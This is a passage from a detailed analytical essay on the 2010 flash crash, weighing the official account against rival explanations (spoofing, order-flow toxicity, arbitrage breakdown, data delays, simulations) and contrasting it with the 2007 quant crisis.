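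The 16 intermediaries with the most trades were classed as *high-frequency traders*, and the other intermediaries, 179 of which traded on 6 May, as *market makers*. The remaining accounts fell into four groups. *Small traders* traded fewer than 10 contracts in a day. *Fundamental buyers* and *fundamental sellers* traded at least 10 and ended the day long or short, respectively, by at least 15% of their volume. Most were probably institutions investing for longer than a day. *Opportunistic traders* were everyone else, including arbitrageurs.

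The researchers identified the intermediaries from their trading before the crash and kept them in the same groups on 6 May. An account that abandoned its usual habits that afternoon therefore still counts as an intermediary, so a finding that intermediaries held small positions during the crash describes their behaviour rather than following from how they were classified. The researchers sorted fundamental traders afresh each day by their closing positions, so a fundamental seller on 6 May is by definition someone who sold more than they bought that day. The label alone is not evidence of whether the account had planned to sell or sold because prices were falling.

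The exact cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers warn that other markets may need different ones. But in 2013, Kirilenko, Mankad and Michailidis found a broadly similar grouping with a machine-learning method that needs no preset cutoffs.

### How the intermediaries behaved

The intermediaries' combined position never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and the halt, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, so the intermediaries could have absorbed less than a fifth of the excess with positions of that size. Both groups bought at first as prices fell, but they did not expand their positions beyond the usual range to absorb the larger sale.

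Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the intermediaries had changed the way they traded. For every second, they related the change in each group's position to the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t−i)/0.25 + error

Here y is the group's position, Δy is its change, and i runs from 0 to 20. Dividing the price change Δp by 0.25 converts it into *ticks*, the smallest steps by which the price can move. The coefficient δ measures how strongly the group returns to its usual position. It was negative for both groups, so each tended to sell when it held a lot. The coefficients β measure how the group trades when the price moves. A second version of the equation lets every coefficient differ between the fall and the recovery. The table gives the result for price changes in the same second.

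| | Ordinary trading | The fall, 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 | The recovery, 2:45:33 to 3:08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders: contracts bought per one-tick rise | +31 | +33 | −9 |
| Market makers: contracts bought per one-tick rise | −15 | −1 | −1 |

In ordinary trading, the market makers bought about 15 contracts in any second when the price dropped a tick, as market makers are expected to do. During the fall, they almost stopped doing this and instead sold about 11 contracts a second after each drop. They bought at longer delays, and over the whole 20 seconds the changes nearly cancelled, so they seem to have been reacting late.

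High-frequency traders, by contrast, normally sold in the same second as the price fell and bought as it rose, and they continued to do so during the crash. Of the price coefficients for the fall, only the one at a four-second delay differed significantly from normal.

"Did not change" is too strong a claim for these numbers. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and the margin of error on the figure of 33 runs from about 19 to 47. The high-frequency traders did not reverse their behaviour, but they could have reacted to prices much more or less than usual without the test detecting it. The equation also explains only 2% to 4% of the second-by-second changes in either group's position, so it leaves out most of what guided these traders. In the recovery, the high-frequency traders did change, from trading with price moves to trading against them.

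### Taking the last contracts at each price

*‘Flash Crash’* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a short account for general readers, suggests why an intermediary would sell into a falling price. It describes the high-frequency traders as timing the market, buying just before prices rose and selling just before they fell.

The trade records show high-frequency traders selling to the last buyers at a price when they expect it to drop. Suppose there are buy orders for 500 contracts at the best price, and slower sellers have filled 400 of them. A high-frequency trader that expects the price to drop sells the last 100. The best buying price then falls one tick, and the high-frequency trader offers to buy at the new price. The slower market maker who bought the last 100 contracts is now down a tick on each, which at $12.50 a contract is a loss of $1,250.

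To measure this, the researchers compared the last 100 contracts sold at each price before the best buying price fell with the first 100 sold at the new price. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders placed 34% of all the orders that sold at once to a waiting buyer. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts at the old price and 15% for the first 100 at the new one. On 6 May the pattern was similar but weaker, with shares of 26%, 39% and 15%. The 6 May figures cover the whole day, not just the half-hour of the crash.

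On a calm day this habit speeds up each price step by a few milliseconds and has little effect on where prices end up. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that it does more harm when prices are already falling, because prices drop through each level sooner and market makers lose money each time. Over time, those losses could lead market makers to hold even smaller positions. The researchers could not estimate the cost to market makers because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

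They concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it. The 2017 journal version is more cautious and makes no causal claim from its regressions, because positions and prices may affect each other within a single second.

### Ordinary rules that fed one another

The table lists what each group did during the fall. The numbers of accounts and shares of volume are for all of 6 May.

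| Group | Accounts | Share of volume | What the group did during the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 10.0% | Sold about 80,000 contracts net, including the program's 35,000 |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 12.0% | Bought about 50,000 net |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 28.6% | Bought about 3,300 net, then sold about 2,000 of them before the halt |
| Market makers | 179 | 9.0% | Bought at most 1,500 net and held them until after the halt |
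| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 40.1% | Bought most of what was left, probably while selling shares |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.3% | Too little to affect the price |

Nearly all of this was routine. The program sold 9% of recent volume, as its operators had instructed. The high-frequency traders traded huge numbers of contracts but kept their combined position to no more than three or four thousand, which the staff report described as their typical practice. Arbitrageurs bought what had become cheap and sold what had become relatively expensive. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the staff report came out, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit".

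The harm came from the way each group's trades became the next group's signal:

1. The program sold, and high-frequency traders bought until they held about as much as they ever did.
2. They then sold, often to one another. Volume jumped, although the group as a whole was taking on few contracts or none.
3. The program read the higher volume as a reason to sell more. Under the 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders exchanged in 14 seconds called for about 2,400 more sales in the following minute, although the group had taken on only about 200.
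4. The price fell, and arbitrageurs passed the fall on to SPY and to individual shares.
5. The fall in shares set off the automatic pauses at other firms. Bids disappeared, and private investors' stop-loss orders sold into the gap.

The weak point in the program's design is step 3. Volume is a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb when the people trading want to hold what they buy, but a poor one when they are passing the same contracts back and forth. In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that the burst of volume made the program sell faster and "probably" increased its effect on the price. "Probably" is appropriate because nobody can observe how fast volume would have grown without the high-frequency traders.

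Without the program's 35,000 contracts, the other fundamental sellers would have sold about 45,000 net, slightly less than the fundamental buyers bought. This is only a rough guide to the program's effect, because it assumes that everyone else would have traded exactly as they did, which is unlikely. Fundamental sellers sold 13 times as much as in the same minutes of the three previous days, and some of them were presumably reacting to a fall that the program had helped to cause. Critics of the official account dispute how much the program contributed to the crash.

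Similarity among traders also contributed to the crash. The similar pause rules mattered because, as the staff report noted, one firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but many firms withdrawing at once can produce a crisis. The hot-potato trading took place among 16 accounts that researchers had selected for their similar trading patterns.

### What the trade records leave out

Trade records contain only filled orders. Between the early afternoon and 2:45:28, the value of waiting buy orders for E-minis dropped from about $2.65 billion to $58 million. Sellers filled some of those orders. Other buyers must have cancelled theirs or failed to replace them, and trade data cannot identify them. The CFTC and SEC did examine CME's order book. They found many more sell orders than buy orders between 2:30 and 2:45, and reported that "certain active traders partially withdrew from the market".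 Kirilenko and colleagues had no order-book data, so they could not tell whether high-frequency traders sold because they saw other traders changing their orders or because they had information of their own. The lack of order data also matters for the later case against Navinder Singh Sarao, because prosecutors accused him of placing orders that he intended to cancel.

The records also cover only the E-mini market. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess E-minis. Kirilenko and colleagues think many of them were selling shares at the same time, but the records do not include those trades. A high-frequency trader who seemed to be selling in a panic might equally have been closing the E-mini half of a position whose other half was in SPY.

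Kirilenko and colleagues inferred each group's "rule" from its trades without seeing the algorithms, and they published only group totals to protect confidentiality. This limits what their study can show about whether the algorithms were alike. Their method groups accounts that trade in similar amounts and hold similarly small positions. Two accounts could meet those conditions with very different strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that the high-frequency traders may have used several. The published figures can show that the high-frequency traders as a group sold about 2,000 contracts before the halt, but not whether all 16 accounts were selling or a few large sellers outweighed the rest.

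## Testing the rival explanations of the 2010 crash

According to the official account, one large sale in a nervous market set off the crash of 6 May, but several people with their own data disputed this. One way to test a causal claim like this is to work out what else must be true if it is right, such as which event came first, and check that against the records. Another is to ask whether the crash would have happened without the supposed cause, which lawyers call the "but-for" test.

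Researchers can't rerun the afternoon without a given factor, so they have to use similar days or simulations to judge whether the crash would still have happened. More than one factor may have been necessary. If the crash needed both the big sale and the fast traders who resold the contracts, removing either would have prevented it, and arguing over which was "the" cause is pointless.

A similar day in 2011 helps to test the "nervous market" part of the explanation. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compares 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled its heaviest message traffic ever. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m., E-mini prices followed much the same path on both days, except that they did not plunge in 2011. Nervousness and heavy traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash. By 2011, though, US exchanges had introduced new trading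 pauses for individual shares, so the big sale was not the only difference between the two days.

### Was the sale too small to matter?

The day after the staff report came out, CME Group objected that the sale was legitimate hedging and too small to have caused the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's volume of 5.7 million. The fund company made less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising, and other traders did not know the total size of its order.

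These figures are consistent with the staff report's. The dispute is over what to compare the sale with. The day's volume includes the hot-potato trades, in which nobody meant to keep the contracts. The sale was large compared with what traders were willing to hold. The 35,000 contracts sold before the halt were about 44% of all fundamental sellers' net sales during the decline, and almost six times the intermediaries' largest combined position.

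The 5% figure also results partly from the program's rule, which was to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. Whenever volume rose by more than 80% from one minute to the next, the program's share of current volume fell below 5%. CME is still right that other traders made over 95% of the sales in the worst minutes.

Kyle, one of the economists who studied the account records, gave a more general reply with Anna Obizhaeva in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They measure time by a market's pace of trading instead of by the clock. On that scale, seemingly small sales in five crashes, including that of 2010, were far larger than the orders institutions routinely execute. But according to Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Kyle and Obizhaeva found that prices in flash crashes fell further than their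 theory predicts. The 2010 sale was therefore big enough to move the market, but something else must have amplified the fall.

### Nanex and the timing of the fund's orders

Nanex, a firm that supplies and analyses market data, made a more direct challenge using Waddell & Reed's records of its own trades, which Waddell & Reed provided and Barclays certified as authentic. ai-CIO, a trade publication, reported Nanex's conclusion that most of the selling took place after the crash, during the rebound. Nanex described the program as "very well behaved", saying that it sold in a way meant to avoid moving the price and stopped completely when prices dropped sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then resold them in bursts of 2,000 or more. Nanex's chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the program a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

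Nanex was right that the program sold most of its contracts after the halt, about 40,000 of 75,000. But the official account depends on the other 35,000, which the program sold before the halt.

Aldrich and colleagues describe the program as using both limit and market orders, citing the staff report and Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*, who also had data from Waddell & Reed. Nanex would have a better case if the program had only placed limit orders and waited for buyers, because market orders push the price down more directly. But even limit orders leave less demand for other sellers, since someone who buys 100 contracts from a waiting order no longer needs to buy them from anyone else.

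The high-frequency traders did resell in bursts, but the account records that Kirilenko and colleagues studied show that their net sales before the halt were small, so they must have sold mostly to one another or offset most of their sales with purchases. Nanex could not see this, because public price feeds do not identify traders. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton replied to Nanex that the resales had played a part but that the fund's sale was the first domino. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the program's early sales forced the fast traders to sell.

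### The case against Navinder Sarao

*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give others a false idea of supply or demand. Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, used a program that kept large sell orders several price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders as the price moved, so they rarely traded. To other traders, they looked like heavy selling interest.

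In April 2015, US prosecutors announced 22 criminal charges against Navinder Sarao, and the CFTC sued him. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. A judge in Chicago sentenced him in January 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time, citing his help to the government.

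The CFTC called Sarao "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" that preceded the crash. Its complaint gave the size of his orders but did not estimate how much of the fall they caused. It alleged that on 6 May they amounted to between $170 million and over $200 million of "persistent downward pressure" and for a time made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders. They were almost as large as all the waiting buy orders combined.

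To find out what orders like these do to prices, Aldrich and colleagues used CME's record of the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. They took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and estimated

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ × d(t−1) + error

where r(t) is the percentage price change over five seconds and d(t−1) is the number of contracts waiting for sale minus the number waiting to be bought, five seconds earlier. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program usually placed 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh levels, or 2,400 in all. An extra 2,400 contracts at those levels went with a price change of −0.0135 basis points. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash.

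Even if the orders had the same effect in each of the 54 five-second intervals between 2:41 and 2:45:28, the total effect would be about 0.7 basis points, or roughly one part in 700 of the fall. When 6 May is excluded from the sample, the estimate is even smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Aldrich and colleagues note that the government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, found an effect of similar size in a comparable analysis, although he judged it statistically significant.

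The timing also weakens the case. By the prosecutors' account, Sarao cancelled the orders at about 2:40, before the steep fall. The government accused him of similar conduct on at least eleven other days, and none of them had a comparable crash.

These results don't rule out an effect from Sarao's orders. The regression averages over many ordinary days and assumes that twice the imbalance has twice the effect, so it could miss a larger effect on a volatile afternoon, when large, visible sell orders might have led some algorithms to stop trading. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this after the fact. They conclude that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that even if he was, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He was guilty either way, because spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows.

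### One-sided order flow

Another explanation starts with the market makers' losses. In 2011, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that market makers suffer when orders keep arriving on the same side. They buy from a stream of sellers, the price drops, and they lose on what they bought. If this goes on for long enough, they leave. Easley and colleagues call such order flow "toxic" and measure it by dividing trading into n buckets of equal volume V:

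VPIN = Σ |V(buy) − V(sell)| / (n × V)

V(buy) and V(sell) are the volumes that buyers and sellers initiated in each bucket. If sellers initiated 8,000 of a bucket's 10,000 contracts and buyers initiated 2,000, the imbalance is 0.6. If each side initiated 5,000, it is zero. If the explanation is right, VPIN should rise before market makers withdraw. Easley and colleagues reported that it rose in the hours and days before the crash.

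Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before, and most of its power to predict volatility came from a mechanical link with how heavily people were trading. Their findings undermine both VPIN as a warning signal and the main evidence that toxicity built up in advance. The idea that market makers back away from one-sided selling still has support, because the account records show that they almost stopped buying promptly as prices fell.

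### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen point to arbitrage between E-minis and SPY, which normally lets a seller of E-minis draw on buyers in the stock market too. When this arbitrage fails, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market.

Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence, which they call "suggestive", includes the order in which shares fell. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash and that the shares affected first were the first to crash. The fund company blamed for the crash traded most of its contracts after the link between E-minis and SPY had broken. At the widest gap, the E-mini's selling price was more than 1% below SPY's buying price. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken link cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to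 6% of the value of the sale.

However, arbitrage broke down too late to have started the E-mini's crash. Aldrich and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate that arbitrage failed at about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling fast for several minutes. The failure may have deepened the last minute of the fall and slowed the recovery.

The breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have been a result of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues measured how quickly SPY orders on Nasdaq responded to price changes in the E-mini. Right up to the halt, the response arrived within 7 to 8 milliseconds, so the communication lines were working. They suggest instead that arbitrageurs reached the position limits set by the firms that guarantee their trades. In an ordinary market, prices move both ways, so an arbitrageur can soon close both halves of a trade. During a one-way fall,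 the arbitrageur keeps buying E-minis and selling SPY until both positions reach their limits. After the halt, the millisecond response disappeared and did not return until about 2:55.

Ananth Madhavan studied fragmentation, the spread of trading in the same security across many exchanges. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, published by the CFA Institute, he found that his measures of fragmentation helped to explain which prices moved most. Fragmentation can't explain the first stage of the crash, because the E-mini traded on a single exchange. It better explains the second stage, when some shares and funds collapsed and others barely moved. But the association doesn't show that fragmentation caused the collapses, since fragmented securities may have been fragile for other reasons.

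### Late price reports

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause while examining these markets. SPY trades made away from the exchanges, almost a fifth of the day's SPY volume, had to appear in the public price feed within 90 seconds. At 2:42:45 some of them began to arrive late. The delay grew, and because the late reports weren't marked as late, the feed jumped back and forth between current prices and old, higher ones. On 6 May there were 878 quarter-second intervals in which the highest and lowest prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days they examined had more than one.

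A trading program that relied on this feed might reasonably have stopped trading. The late reports received a warning label at 2:46:18, when the delay reached 90 seconds. Aldrich and colleagues also found that prices kept falling after the E-mini's halt and began to rise only about 15 seconds later, when the faulty reports briefly stopped. If that timing is right, the halt may have helped mainly by giving the feed time to catch up.

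The data-delay explanation was presented as preliminary, and caution is warranted because the fall began before the data reports went wrong, and heavy trading could have caused the delays. Testing the explanation further would require knowing which data feeds the algorithms used. The staff report did not consider data delays the primary cause.

### Rerunning the crash on a computer

Researchers can apply the but-for test directly in a simulation by building a market of artificial traders, removing one feature and seeing whether prices still crash. Simulations can show that a mechanism could cause a crash, but not that it caused the one on 6 May.

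Aldrich and colleagues built a very simple simulation. Two fast traders follow a trend rule. If the price has dropped at least two ticks over two periods, they sell to every buyer at the best price and then quote one tick lower. If it has risen, they do the reverse. A third agent represents everyone else and trades at random. A run counts as a crash if the price moves 5% in either direction within about a minute. To imitate the large sale, they raised the probability that the third agent's trades were sales from 50% to 54%, and did the same for the probability that its new quotes were offers to sell. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

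| Chance that the ordinary trader acts in a period | Runs that crashed, balanced trading | Runs that crashed, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Extra selling made crashes more frequent, but the number of ordinary traders mattered much more. When there were few of them, the market crashed even without a large seller. The trend rule makes such crashes almost inevitable, though, because once two fast traders are alone in the market, each sale by one prompts the other to sell. Aldrich and colleagues describe the rule as stylised, not as an accurate picture of real high-frequency traders.

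Mark Paddrik and colleagues built a fuller model of the E-mini market in 2012. According to Gao and colleagues, it produced a generic flash crash but only roughly matched the shape of the real one, and it came with no detailed analysis of what each kind of trader did. Their own 2024 model moves in steps of a tenth of a second and matches orders as a real exchange does. *Fundamental traders* buy when the price is below their estimate of value, and buy more as the gap widens. *Momentum traders* follow trends, and *noise traders* act at random. *Market makers* quote prices to buy and sell until they reach an inventory limit. They then cancel their quotes, sell at whatever price they can get until their position is safe, and pause.

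Gao and colleagues fitted the model to trading on the morning of 6 May and added a large seller following the 9% rule. In the simulation, market makers bought until about 2:41, when many of them reached their limits and began to sell to the others, who soon reached their own. Prices dropped more than 4% in 90 seconds. Gao and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and recorded the median size of the crash over many runs.

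- **The seller's share of volume.** A seller taking a small share caused only a limited fall. The crash deepened as the share rose to about 5%, then stayed much the same. By that point the price fell far enough for fundamental traders to absorb the whole sale. In this model, slowing the program from 9% to 6% would have achieved almost nothing.
- **The market makers' inventory limit.** Raising the limit at first made the crash worse, because market makers had more to dump when they reached it. Above about 8,000 contracts each, a higher limit made the crash milder, because fewer of them reached it. With no limit there would be no crash.
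- **How often fundamental traders act.** Each could normally act only once every ten seconds, while market makers could act at every step. When fundamental traders could act as often, the crash shrank to a small shock.

Changing any one of these conditions far enough prevents the crash, so the model has at least three but-for causes.

The match with the real price chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues adjusted the seller's settings, the inventory limit and the fundamental traders' speed until the model produced a realistic crash, and they needed a seller with 120,000 contracts instead of the actual 75,000. They also estimated the "fundamental value" from that day's actual prices, including prices after the rebound, so the simulated recovery is partly built in. It is also doubtful that the simulated market makers behave like the real ones. The turning point in the model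 is 8,000 contracts for *each* market maker, while all the real intermediaries together held 6,000, and the real market makers kept their contracts until after the halt. The model shows that market makers can produce a flash crash by dumping contracts, but they dumped far fewer on 6 May than in the simulation.

Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, studied how a flash crash might spread. They adapted Paddrik's model to represent trading in individual shares and added funds that borrow to invest and own some of the same shares. In the simulations, losses spread through forced sales, as in August 2007, but in minutes instead of days. More overlap between portfolios made the system more stable in some circumstances. When overlap was high, spreading each fund's money over more shares did not consistently speed up or slow down the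 contagion.

The model does not reproduce the events of 6 May. It has no futures contract linking the shares and only one place to trade, so it can't be used to test the arbitrage or fragmentation accounts. It also differs from the official account, in which the fall spread mainly through arbitrage rather than through forced sales by indebted funds.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations concern different moments in the crash, so they can all be partly right. A large sale may have started the fall in a market already short of buyers. One-sided selling could then have discouraged market makers, while fast traders resold contracts to one another. Broken arbitrage fits both the last minute before the halt and the slow recovery, and fragmentation fits the uneven collapse of individual shares. CME's figures are compatible with this account, but its conclusion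 that the sale was harmless is incompatible with it.

Nanex and the staff report disagree about whether the program's first 35,000 contracts affected the price. If they did not, the official account no longer explains what triggered the crash. The staff report is more convincing here, because someone had to absorb those contracts and the intermediaries had little capacity to take them on. The government's claim that Sarao contributed materially to the crash conflicts with Aldrich and colleagues' estimates, and the evidence favours the estimates.

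A less obvious conflict is over how much any trigger matters. Aldrich and colleagues support the official account as a sufficient explanation, but they also suggest that the market may have been in a critical state, in which any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. In that case, the sale might pass the but-for test for the crash at 2:45 that afternoon, but stopping it might not have prevented a crash, because another trade could have set one off an hour later.

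What ended the crash is also disputed. The staff report credits the five-second halt, and Aldrich and colleagues suggest the late price reports may have mattered more. In Gao and colleagues' model, which has no halt, prices recover once they are low enough to attract buyers.

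## Deciding whether a failure was correlated or interactive

Both crashes probably began with large sales in a nervous market, so the trigger alone does not show whether a failure was correlated or interactive. In 2007 the selling hurt funds that held the same shares as the seller, whereas in 2010 it set off a chain of reactions among traders with very different positions. Lo gives a similar account, in which the 2007 portfolios had converged on a similar selection of shares, while in 2010 "seemingly unrelated activities" reinforced one another. Six questions help an investigator classify a failure and notice where the classification oversimplifies.

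### Six questions to ask about a crash

1. Did the members hold the same positions beforehand? If they did, one price move could hurt them all.
2. Did losses track similarity of holdings, or place in the chain of trades? In a correlated failure, the members most like the first seller lose most. In an interactive failure, losses depend on who traded with whom, and when.
3. Would the failure survive if every member were a copy of one of them? The copies should replace only the population under study, because a whole market of identical sellers would have no buyers.
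4. Would it survive without one of the classes of trader? If not, the failure needed that class to react to the others.
5. How fast did it run? Speed is weak evidence by itself, since a million faulty alarm clocks fail in the same minute and a feedback loop can take weeks. It helps more to see whether losses arrived all at once or grew from round to round.
6. What ended it, and what failed to end it? A pause can break a chain of reactions, but it does not change what anyone holds.

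| Question | August 2007 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions beforehand? | Probably. The funds' portfolios seem to have overlapped, though no outsider has seen them | No. The fund company was selling, the fast traders held little, and arbitrageurs held E-minis against shares |
| What did losses track? | Similarity. Quant funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August while index funds did not | Place in the chain. Late stop-loss orders sold at terrible prices, while the fastest traders profited |
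| Would copies have failed? | Yes, and probably worse | Not in the same way, because the chain needed a seller, resellers and arbitrageurs |
| Would it have happened without one class's part in it? | Yes without the market makers' withdrawal, but with smaller losses | Probably not without the large seller; unclear without the fast traders |
| How fast? | Days, with losses growing after Tuesday | Minutes, with the steepest fall just before the halt |
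| What ended it? | The sellers finished, new investors arrived, or both. Overnight closures did not end it | A five-second halt, low prices or a repaired data feed, while the large seller was still selling |

The last row separates the crashes most clearly. In August 2007 the US stock market closed for more than 17 hours every night, which gave everyone time to think, but the losses resumed each morning until Friday. In 2010 prices began to recover within moments of a five-second halt, although the seller had not finished selling.

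Asking whether identical copies would also have failed can show whether a failure required traders that differed, but not whether it required traders to interact, because copies can also fail by reacting to one another. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, two identical trend-followers crashed the market by themselves once few other traders remained.

Removing a whole class of traders from the market is also a crude test, because it removes whatever good the class did. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess E-minis in 2010, so without them the price would presumably have fallen further. It is more informative to imagine the crash without one particular reaction. If the fund company's program had ignored the surge in trading and sold 9% of normal volume each minute, about 530 contracts, it would have sold about 7,000 contracts by the time of the halt instead of 35,000. The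 program's response to other people's trading therefore accounts for about four-fifths of what it sold on the way down. It is uncertain how much less the price would have fallen, because other investors were also selling heavily.

### Why neither crash is a pure case

The quant funds of 2007 were similar in that they shared positions, but they also interacted, because they hurt one another by selling. Khandani and Lo quote Matthew Rothman of Lehman Brothers, who wrote that the industry's risk models had not allowed for quant managers "creating our own contagion".

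The market makers' suspected withdrawal may also have been an interaction between different kinds of trader. Khandani and Lo offer two possible reasons for it. If the market makers left because they had lost money on Monday and Tuesday, they were reacting to the funds' selling. If their firms were cutting risk after unrelated losses on credit, the market makers and the funds were responding separately to the same mortgage crisis. The timing doesn't settle which reason is right, because the withdrawal followed two losing days but the credit crisis was also getting worse that week.

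The 2010 crash required traders in different roles. One sold, others resold, and still others carried the fall into the stock market. But the hot-potato trading also depended on a similarity among the fast traders, since contracts kept circulating because the group did not want to hold many of them. If half of the 16 fast traders had been willing to keep what they bought until the next day, those contracts would have stopped circulating, volume would have risen less, and the program would have sold more slowly. The group totals that Kirilenko and colleagues published do not make clear how alike the 16 were.

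The August 2007 crash was probably mainly a correlated failure, made worse by interaction among the algorithms. Interaction was probably the main cause in May 2010, though similarity among the algorithms made that crash worse. The studies do not measure the proportions, so any percentage given for either crash is a guess.

### Losing together without being alike

People often infer from joint losses that the losers used the same strategy. In LSE's *AI and the stock market* (2025), the doctoral researcher Maximilian Goehmann blames the 2010 crash on "a lot of algorithms with similar settings that were each triggering each other". The account records support his claim that the algorithms triggered each other, but give little support to his claim that their settings were similar. High-frequency traders and market makers normally responded to price moves in opposite ways, and arbitrageurs bought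 what the program sold.

The events of 2007 show more clearly why this inference is unsafe. A market maker who took the opposite side of the unwinding funds' trades by buying from them lost money on the same days. Portfolios of cheap shares and momentum portfolios, whose returns had diverged in July, also lost money at the same time. Khandani and Lo calculate that a price-momentum portfolio with 8:1 leverage would have lost about 31% over 8 and 9 August.

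Traders may lose money together because they own the same shares, because they all bought from the same desperate seller, or because their lenders all demanded more collateral in the same week. An investigator can distinguish these causes only with evidence from before the crash of what each trader held and which rules it followed.

### Triggers and causes

Large sales probably started both crashes, so the trigger is little help in classifying them. A trigger also explains little if similar events have done no such harm on other days. The fund company's earlier, slower sale of E-minis, for example, set off no comparable collapse.

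The 2007 sales seem to have started in the mortgage market. Khandani and Lo cite an estimate by the economist Markus Brunnermeier that total expected mortgage losses were about as large as the wealth lost in a 2% or 3% drop in the US stock market, and a drop of that size is not especially unusual. Such losses do not normally ruin hedge funds in an unrelated market, but they did in 2007 because the funds had borrowed heavily and held overlapping portfolios. If the first seller had found the cash elsewhere, the leverage and the overlap would have remained, and another seller could have triggered similar losses later.

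A regulator who removes only the trigger therefore leaves the population of algorithms as fragile as before. This is easy to forget when the trigger is an identifiable person, as Navinder Sarao was.

### Likeness that appears only under stress

Traders with different strategies may still have similar rules for when to stop trading or sell. The firms that paused in May 2010 ran many different strategies, but their systems were all set to stop after a large price move. In August 2007, according to Khandani and Lo, the first losses spread by triggering other funds' stop-loss and deleveraging policies. A survey of these firms' strategies before either crash would have missed this similarity unless it covered when each firm would stop trading or sell.

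The 2010 account records contain a measurable example. When the price dropped on an ordinary day, market makers' purchases offset roughly half of what high-frequency traders sold in the same second. During the crash, they offset almost none of it. Market makers had stopped absorbing the high-frequency traders' sales without adopting their strategy, which is nearly as bad for a falling price as both groups following the same strategy.

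Agents can also become alike by watching one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how an agent with little evidence of its own may follow the crowd. The paper argues that building the agents on different models would not prevent this, because they are responding to each other's actions. How readily AI agents do this is less clear. In an experiment the paper cites, by Hansen and Lee (2025), language models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Still, an investigator who finds agents acting alike during a crash cannot assume that they were alike before it.

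### An estimate of similarity in the 2010 crash

Meng and Chen (2026) estimate in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* that the similarity of trading algorithms rose from about 0.45 in calm markets to about 0.85 during the 2010 crash. If the estimate were sound, it would be strong evidence that the crash was partly a correlated failure.

In their model, AI investor i receives the signal

x(i) = f + ρη + √(1 − ρ²) × ν(i)

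where f is the real pattern that the investor is trying to detect, η is an error common to all AI investors, and ν(i) is the investor's own error. The similarity ρ runs from 0, when all errors are independent, to 1, when everyone makes the same error. If both kinds of error are equally large, the correlation between two investors' errors is ρ². The estimates therefore imply a rise in that correlation from 0.20 to 0.72.

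Meng and Chen write that they used tick-level data, a record of each trade or price change, but other parts of their paper contradict this. In the abstract they describe their work on the 2010 crash as a simulation, in a footnote they leave the analysis of proprietary high-frequency data to future research, and in the conclusion they acknowledge that their evidence relies on calibrated simulations. They give no formula or margin of error for the 0.85. They propose three ways to measure ρ, but these rely on quarterly holdings or the text of company filings, which could not reveal a change that lasted half an hour. Public price data do not identify who traded, so they could not supply the figure either.

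Even with perfect data, there would also be the difficulty that correlations between traders rise in a crash even if nobody's strategy changes. Suppose each trader's orders are the sum of a shared reaction to the market and a personal component of constant size. The correlation between two traders is then c/(c + 1), where c is the variance of the shared part divided by the variance of the personal part. A correlation of 0.45 requires c to be 0.82, and a correlation of 0.85 requires 5.67. Market swings about 2.6 times their usual size would be enough to raise the correlation from 0.45 to 0.85, and the swings on 6 May were far larger.

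The estimate deserves almost no weight as a measurement. The idea behind it is plausible, and the account records of how market makers behaved are better evidence for a weaker version of it.

### August 2024: the yen carry trade

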